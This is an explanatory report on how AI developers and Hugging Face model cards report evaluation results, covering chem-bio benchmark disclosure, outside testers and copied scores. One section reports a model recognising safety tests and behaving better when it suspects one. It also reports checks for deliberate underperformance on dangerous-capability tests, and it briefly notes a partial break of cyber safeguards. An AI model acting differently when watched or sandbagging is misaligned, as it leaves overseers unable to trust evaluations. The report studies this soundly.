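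### What three reports from 2025 left out

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers the steps in the table above and details such as the number of questions, how the answers were graded and how the human experts were recruited.

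*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) then applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. Two of them independently judged most of the benchmarks, all three discussed the results, and the companies could object before publication. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and eight of those were fully met.

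Reporting on individual benchmarks was worse. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria on its best-reported benchmark, and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 on a set of long questions about biological risk. For their virology tests, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

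Google DeepMind's chart left out human scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models, so a reader would have seen a moderate improvement. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, which showed that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison somewhat favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. It also doesn't prove that Google DeepMind was wrong to place the model below its threshold, since a model can do well on a written test without being much help in a laboratory. But readers needed to know that the model was already at about expert level on these tests.

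The o3 report shows a different problem, which is that an easier version of a test can hide a real improvement. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's creators later ran the harder version, in which a model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The creators published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned readers that the easier version might be near its ceiling.

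None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Without an example, it is hard to interpret results such as Claude Opus 4's score on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. The questions could have tested memory or the ability to plan, which would help an attacker to very different degrees.

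These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so the results are weak evidence about the average developer. They are also out of date. Anthropic's Fable 5 card describes the elicitation for its two CB-2 tests in more detail, including the eight attempts per model and the limits on time and tokens.

### Comparisons of more developers

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scores 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside testers. Each report is scored from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information. The scores measure how fully a report describes the evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

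| Information | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What was tested | 1.25 |
| How it was tested | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choices made | 1.10 |
| Review and feedback | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process, including conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The categories where reports scored lowest matter a great deal for dangerous capabilities, because a tester with two days and a model that refuses questions will find less than one with two months and a helpful-only version. Only 7 of the 20 reports described the testers' access or resources. Only three, all from developers, disclosed anything about how testers were chosen, their contracts or their conflicts of interest. The seven reports by outside testers averaged 0.97 across all nine categories, compared with 0.80 for the developers'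 reports, but all seven scored zero for integrity.

The survey is broad but coarse, since a score of 1 can cover anything from a sentence to several pages. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has compared individual companies' disclosures in two tables, one published in July 2025 and the other, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), that November. In July 2026 it graded nine companies on risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

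| Developer | Biological test results, July 2025 | November 2025 | Risk assessment grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Numbers | Numbers | C+ |
| OpenAI | Numbers | Numbers | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Numbers | Numbers | C+ |
| Meta | Tests mentioned, no numbers | Tests mentioned, no numbers | D+ |
| xAI | No model card found | Numbers, but no risk threshold | D− |
| DeepSeek | None | None | F |
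| Z.ai | None | None | F |
| Alibaba | Not covered | None | F |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not covered | F |

xAI improved the most in 2025, when it published a card for Grok 4. But by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure that connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release. Such numbers tell readers something about the model but not what the company would do about a bad result.

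Seven experts awarded the grades, choosing their own weights and considering matters beyond reporting, such as rewards for people who find security flaws. They used evidence up to June 3, six days before Anthropic published the Fable 5 card. A short entry in a comparison like this can also be wrong or too generous. For example, the Future of Life Institute credited Gemini 2.5 Pro's report with human baselines for these tests, but Reed and colleagues did not find any when they checked the benchmarks one by one.

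### Who controls the text of outside findings

The public usually learns of outside testers' findings through the developer's model card. The developer decides how much to include, where to put it and how to summarize it. In the institute's first comparison, the findings took up two of the 122 pages on Claude 4, five of about 32 on o3, and half a page out of 17 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic quotes METR and the UK AI Security Institute at length, so readers can compare their words with its own summary. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it relied partly on information from Anthropic. It wanted more time, tests and information to make a more confident assessment. Anthropic's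 opening summary describes METR's testing as "consistent with" its own conclusion. This is accurate, but readers could easily mistake METR's weaker finding for independent confirmation.

The card's opening summary also describes Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Within a few hours, the UK institute found a way to get the model to answer single questions about attacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. It was still testing at release and had not reliably obtained a complete long attack. The institute warned that the time and effort it spent did not measure how robust the safeguards were. A public contest also supports the summary, since about 100,000 attempts on similar safeguards produced no method that worked on most tasks. But the summary does not mention the institute's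 partial success.

Outside testers may also get a different version of the model than customers do. The UK institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 for hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes how testing different versions caused confusion about Mythos Preview. Some outsiders had tested an earlier version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The April version was much better at developing attacks, but many of the first benchmarks were too close to saturation to show it.

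Testers have more control when they publish their own results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of its tests, and Willison (2026) links to the institute's own evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking ability. But publishing does not give testers any say over a model's release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside testing is of limited use if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe and the company has no duty to listen to them. Better reporting would help with the first problem, because readers could at least see what the testers could not check.

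### When a model recognizes a test

A test result is less informative if the model behaves differently in situations it classifies as tests. Fattahi (2026) lists this among the main findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries back. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 detected that a pharmacy system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a drug. In its reasoning, it labeled the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out the correct behavior for the evaluation.

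Anthropic tried to measure how much Mythos 5's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior by suppressing patterns in its internal activity that are related to being tested. Suppressing one of three patterns clearly reduced the model's remarks about tests and increased its misbehavior, such as bypassing approval steps. Suppressing the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. Mythos 5's published behavior scores are therefore probably somewhat better than they would be if it never suspected a test. Anthropic cannot say exactly how often the model suspects one, because its three main measures of this awareness agree only weakly.

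A model might fail a test of dangerous capabilities on purpose. Anthropic had Mythos Preview check 2,440 transcripts for signs of this, and a researcher read the nine it flagged most strongly. In two, the helpful-only model reasoned that it should not try too hard to evade DNA screening. In six, it considered refusing but then made a full effort. In the last, it avoided an unfair shortcut. Anthropic found no concerning case in the final Mythos 5.

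This is useful evidence, but it depends on one Claude model detecting another's intentions, and the sample did not include the tests that mattered most to the CB-2 decision. Anthropic replies that several of those tests, such as the crop exercise, were harmless tasks that the model had no reason to resist. This addresses the concern about refusals better than the concern that a model might deliberately underperform to hide its capabilities.

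### Security reasons for leaving details out

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this material. An attacker could be helped by a full question about a dangerous pathogen, a model's successful answer, or a detailed account of the prompts and tools that produced the model's best results. Published questions can also end up in training data. Dyno Therapeutics kept its sequences unpublished, so Anthropic could be confident that Mythos 5 had not been trained on them.

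Reed and colleagues suggest ways around most of these problems. A developer can publish one example question with the pathogen's name removed. If it can't publish its elicitation methods, it can show them to an independent group, which then states publicly that the work followed good practice. Their scoring gave credit for details withheld for security reasons if a third party had vouched for them.

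Security is a poor reason to omit most of the rest. The number of questions, the experts' average score, the version of the model tested and a statement of which results would have led to a stricter decision would be of almost no use to an attacker. Developers may object that the science is too young for fixed rules, and the mixed evidence on Mythos 5 supports that objection. Reed and colleagues therefore ask only that developers publish an indicative set of results in advance. Developers can later depart from it if they explain why.

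When a third party vouches for hidden details, readers must trust that third party. Readers would have more reason to do so if outside testers disclosed who chose them, who paid them and how much access they had.

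## Evaluation results in model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models there. Companies, universities and hobbyists post them, and many are modified copies of a few well-known models. The cards range from full reports to a few generated lines, and a score on a card may be for a different version of the model.

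### A text file with a header

Each model has a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. The model card is a file in that folder called README.md, which the site displays as the model's main page. Hugging Face's documentation recommends describing the model, its intended uses and limits, training, datasets and evaluation results, and cites the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues. The owner decides how much to write.

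A model card begins with a header of labeled fields that software can read, such as the license, the language, the training datasets and the model from which this one derives. Hugging Face uses the header to filter searches and link related models. Owners can fill it in by hand or through a form, and many programs add fields automatically when someone uploads a model. Scores can appear in both the header and the text, so an owner who corrects a score in one place may forget the other.

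### Two formats for a score

The older format, called model-index, puts scores in the header. Hugging Face's documentation includes an entry for Yi-34B, a language model from the Chinese company 01.AI. In shortened form, it looks like this:

```
model-index:
  - name: Yi-34B
    results:
      - dataset:
          name: ai2_arc
        metrics:
          - type: AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot)
            value: 64.59
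        source:
          name: Open LLM Leaderboard
```

The model scored 64.59% on a school science test, with 25 worked examples in the prompt. The score comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face's team tested open models, according to the company's *Leaderboards and Evaluations*. The number of examples appears only in the metric's name, so a program would have to extract it from the name.

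Most model owners entered their own scores, and some leaderboards relied on those scores. MTEB is a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers, which search engines can compare. According to Hugging Face's *MTEB*, developers could submit results to the benchmark's leaderboard by adding them to the header of any model's README. The leaderboard has since stopped accepting scores this way, to ensure high-quality metadata.

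The newer format puts scores in separate files, in a folder called .eval_results. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* has an example for GSM8K, the school mathematics test. This is most of it:

```
- dataset:
    id: openai/gsm8k
    task_id: gsm8k
  value: 96.8
  notes: '8-shot CoT'
  date: '2024-07-16'
```

The note means that the prompt contained eight worked examples with written reasoning. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, only the dataset, task and value are required. The date, notes and source link are optional, so an owner can publish a valid score without reporting any test settings.

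The format also leaves some doubt about units. Hugging Face's page on evaluation results gives a sample GPQA score as 0.412, while Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* gives one as 76.1. A person would guess that 0.412 means 41.2%, but a program that ranks models needs a rule for converting such scores, or it will rank the first model far too low.

### How a community score reaches a model's page

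Hugging Face introduced the new files in February 2026 as part of Community Evals, a feature that is still unfinished. The company wanted to bring together scores that were scattered across papers, model cards and evaluation sites and often disagreed (Hugging Face, *Community Evals*, 2026).

A benchmark's owner first uploads the questions as a dataset and adds a file that defines the test. If the test uses Inspect AI, an open-source testing program, the file also specifies the prompt and the grading. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, prompts models for an explanation, an answer and a confidence level, and uses OpenAI's o3-mini to grade the answer. Hugging Face then has to approve the benchmark. The company began with a shortlist of four benchmarks, and OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026) covers 11. Scores on other tests can still appear in the text of a card, but they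 are not added to an official leaderboard.

Next, someone adds a score to the model's repository. The model's owner can do this directly, and anyone else can propose one through a pull request, a suggested change that the owner can accept or reject. A proposed score appears on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard while the request is still open, so an outsider can publish a result without the owner's permission.

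The owner can remove the score by closing the request. Hugging Face presents this as the remedy for a disputed score, but an owner could just as easily remove a correct score that makes the model look bad. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the site records every change to the files and who made it. That helps people who check the history, but most visitors will only look at the model's page.

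The benchmark's maintainers can also hide a model if they dispute its results, according to a newer version of Hugging Face's documentation. The model then disappears from the leaderboard, and its score on that benchmark disappears from the model's page.

Labels next to each score indicate where it came from.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Verified | A valid digital token shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI |
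| Community | Someone submitted the score in a pull request that is still open |
| Source | The score links to test logs or another outside source |
| Leaderboard | The score links to the benchmark |

A score labeled "community" may not come from an independent test. Hugging Face offers scripts that extract scores from model cards and open pull requests automatically, so the score may be the developer's own number, submitted by someone else. The label applies only while the pull request is open, so a score loses it once the owner accepts the request, even if an outsider ran the test.

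EvalEval's converter addresses some of these problems. It copies results from the shared database described in *Every Eval Ever*, compares each score with those already in the repository and in open requests, and flags any conflict. A person then has to approve the submission. Each score links back to its full record, which can include the settings, although the Evaluation Cards audit found that most records lacked some of them. The database has grown to about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models, but the converter handles only four benchmarks.

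### What the verified label covers

The verified label is the strongest of the four because it is tied to a particular run of the test. If the run used the benchmark's own definition, readers also know the prompt and the grader. Hugging Face asks that ordinary scores match the definition, but readers mostly have to trust the submitter.

Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes a verified result as "independently verified", which slightly overstates what the label requires. The published condition covers where the test ran and with what software, but not who started it, so a developer could presumably test its own model on the service and get the label. That would still be better evidence than a number typed into a file, because others could audit the run.

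The label also can't rule out contamination. Hugging Face acknowledges that its system will not stop developers from training on test sets or close the gap between benchmark scores and real use.

EvalEval's website also has a verified mark, but it means something different from Hugging Face's. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, it shows that an organization submitted the data through its own Hugging Face account. A developer's untested claim could therefore be marked as verified on EvalEval's site but not on Hugging Face.

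### The 32,111 cards of 2022

Before these features existed, Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined every card on the site for *What's documented in AI?* (2024). On October 1, 2022, Hugging Face had 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
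|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Fewer than one card in six had a filled-in evaluation section. Liang and colleagues used a program to sort the sentences by topic and found evaluation results in only 26.9% of these sections, which would be about 4% of all cards. The program probably missed some results, such as those in tables. The scores they found were mostly averages over a whole test set, not broken down by group as Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

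The evaluation section was also becoming rarer. The share of cards with a training section was rising, probably in part because software can fill in training settings automatically, whereas someone has to run a test to get a score.

### Did better cards lead to more downloads?

Liang and colleagues also ran a trial on 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The researchers uploaded 26 of them in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

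The comparison group matters because downloads can change across the whole site. The estimated effect is:

(change for models with new cards) − (change for the comparison models)

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and by 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was about zero. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for the models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. The average rise across all 42 models was roughly 12%.

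Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch is not very convincing. Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have reduced downloads of the comparison models as well. With only 16 models in the successful batch, a few unusual ones could have produced much of the result.

The trial gives modest support to the idea that a good card attracts users. It can't show whether evaluation results contributed, because the new cards added everything at once, including instructions for using the model. More downloads also don't mean that people chose the right model.

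Later studies find the same association but don't test its cause. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that more popular models have more complete cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) links popularity to longer cards with code examples and links to papers. Well-known companies tend to have both popular models and staff to write documentation, which could explain the association even if the cards don't attract users.

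### Newer counts

Cards have become more common since 2022, but it is surprisingly hard to find out how many contain scores.

| Study | What it examined | Relevant finding |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | 15.4% had an evaluation section |
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million models, 2025 | 67% had a card, with a median length of 238 words |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards, 2025 | More than 90% included evaluation metrics |
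| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | No generated record had an entry for metrics |

The second row comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). The rise from 43% to 67% is probably real, because both studies tried to cover the whole site and checking whether a card exists is easy.

The other two results are nearly opposite, and neither is a good estimate for the whole site. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used a small sample that covered many types and sizes of model. A random sample of 100 cards can be large enough, but a varied selection will contain a far smaller share of abandoned experiments than the site does.

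The zero almost certainly reflects the software Erfan and colleagues used, which reads a model's page and fills in a standard inventory of its parts and documentation. The program also found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, yet *Learning From the Best* describes an intended-use section in the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear. The zero does show that software has trouble reading scores from these cards, which is one of the problems the new score files should reduce.

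### Scores from the original model

Many models on the site are altered versions of other models. Someone may fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, merge it with other models by combining their weights (parameters), or quantize it, which compresses the model to fit on a smaller computer by storing each weight less precisely. All three can change how well the model does on a test.

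Laufer and colleagues traced 146 models on Hugging Face back to a version of IBM's Granite 3.1. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by compression, and the rest were derived from those 18 over further generations. Across the site, they found that model cards tend to get shorter from one generation to the next and to rely more on templates and generated text. Someone who has spent an hour compressing a model may not want to spend a day testing it, and the original's card already has a table of scores.

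In 2023, Tom Jobbins posted compressed versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B on Hugging Face under the name TheBloke. His model card lists the files with their sizes and a short comment on the quality of each. Below that, under the heading "Original model card", it reproduces Meta's card, including a score of 45.3 on MMLU that Meta measured on the uncompressed model. The smallest file stores most of the weights in two or three bits instead of 16, and Jobbins warns of "significant quality loss", but his card doesn't give an MMLU score for any of the compressed files.

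Jobbins labeled the copied text clearly, so a careful reader would not be misled. But someone who searches the page for "MMLU" will find 45.3, and a program that collects scores from model cards could easily record that number as the compressed model's score.

The error in a copied score depends on how the model was changed and which test is used. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) tested several versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B on medical licensing questions translated into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste.

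| Version of Gemma 4 12B | Accuracy | Error if its card repeated the original's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | None |
| Compressed to four bits | 48.6% | 6.6 points too high |
| Fine-tuned on Tetun medical questions, compressed | 53.9% | 1.3 points too high |
| Fine-tuned on Tetun medical questions, uncompressed | 60.9% | 5.8 points too low |

A copied score can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. Judging by the published fractions, the test seems to have only about 300 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 3 points. The 6.6-point loss from compression could be partly due to chance, but the 12.3-point gap between the second row and the last is much harder to explain by chance.

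*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) tested compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in English, though compression may harm performance more in a rare language. On GSM8K, a version with about five bits per weight scored 79.1% and one with about four bits scored 77.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. These scores used a lenient rule for finding the answer in the model's text. Under a strict rule that requires a set format, the same versions scored 37.7% and 14.5%. Compression hardly affected the arithmetic, but it seems to have made the model much worse at following the format. Anyone who retests a compressed model needs to use the original developer's scoring rule, or the comparison may be misleading.

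A merged model has no obvious score to copy, because neither parent's result applies to it and it could be better or worse than both.

Hugging Face advises people who upload compressed versions of a model to link to the original and document differences in performance. Its official leaderboards show only base models by default, which keeps many derived models out of the rankings. Neither measure corrects a score copied into the text of a card.

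### Templates and generated text

When an owner creates a card, Hugging Face offers a button that fills it with a standard template. The template has headings for evaluation data, metrics and results, each followed by the placeholder "[More Information Needed]". If the owner never fills these in, the card looks well organized but contains no results. A researcher who counts headings could wrongly classify the model as documented.

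Software writes some model card sections completely. Liang and colleagues found that 542 of the 639 environmental sections in their sample came word for word from two automated training tools. This text was useful because the tools had measured the emissions, which few developers would have reported otherwise. Evaluation scores from a training program can be useful too, but they usually come from a small part of the developer's own data and are little help in comparing the model with others.

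Erfan and colleagues show that counting filled-in fields can be misleading. Almost all of their 97,940 records had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. Some of the placeholders may come from the program that produced the records. A completeness score that checked only whether a field was empty would still have counted nearly every model as having a description.

### The large open-weight developers

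Developers of the best-known open models usually test them thoroughly but differ in how much they report on the card. DeepSeek's card for R1 has a long comparison table and gives the temperature, maximum output length and number of answers sampled per question (64). Google's cards for Gemma 3 list the number of worked examples in the prompt for many benchmarks. Alibaba's card for Qwen3-8B has instructions for running the model but links elsewhere for benchmark results. On the card for its first model, Mistral 7B, Mistral claimed that the model beat Llama 2 13B on every benchmark tested, but it put the scores in a paper and a launch post.

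A short card is less of a problem when it links to a full report, as these do. The links matter more on Hugging Face than on a company's own website, because people who copy the card for a derived model may keep a claim but drop its link.

Companies that release open-weight models choose their own test settings and the rival models they compare against, as developers of closed models do. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes model cards as giving the author's perspective on what a model can do. But a skeptical reader can download the weights of an open model and repeat the test. LMArena, for instance, retested Llama 4 Maverick using the version Meta had released to the public.

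### What a rerun can settle

An outsider who tests a closed model through its API can't be sure that it is the version the developer tested. Two testers who download a model can confirm that they have identical files, so if their scores differ, the cause must be the test, the software or chance.

That difference was large for LLaMA 65B, a model that Meta released in 2023. EvalEval notes that testers have reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for it. Hugging Face investigated at the time and traced the gap mainly to how the testing programs determined the model's answer. One program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D, while another compared the probabilities it assigned to the full text of the four answers. Outsiders could find the cause because they had both the weights and the programs.

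Hardware costs limit reruns. A small model runs on a home computer, but the largest open models need several expensive processors. Few people will pay for that hardware to check a hobbyist's fine-tune with a few hundred downloads, even though the cards for such models most need checking.

Open weights also reveal little about contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, because most large open-weight developers don't publish that data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes it for its OLMo models, so outsiders can search it for test questions.
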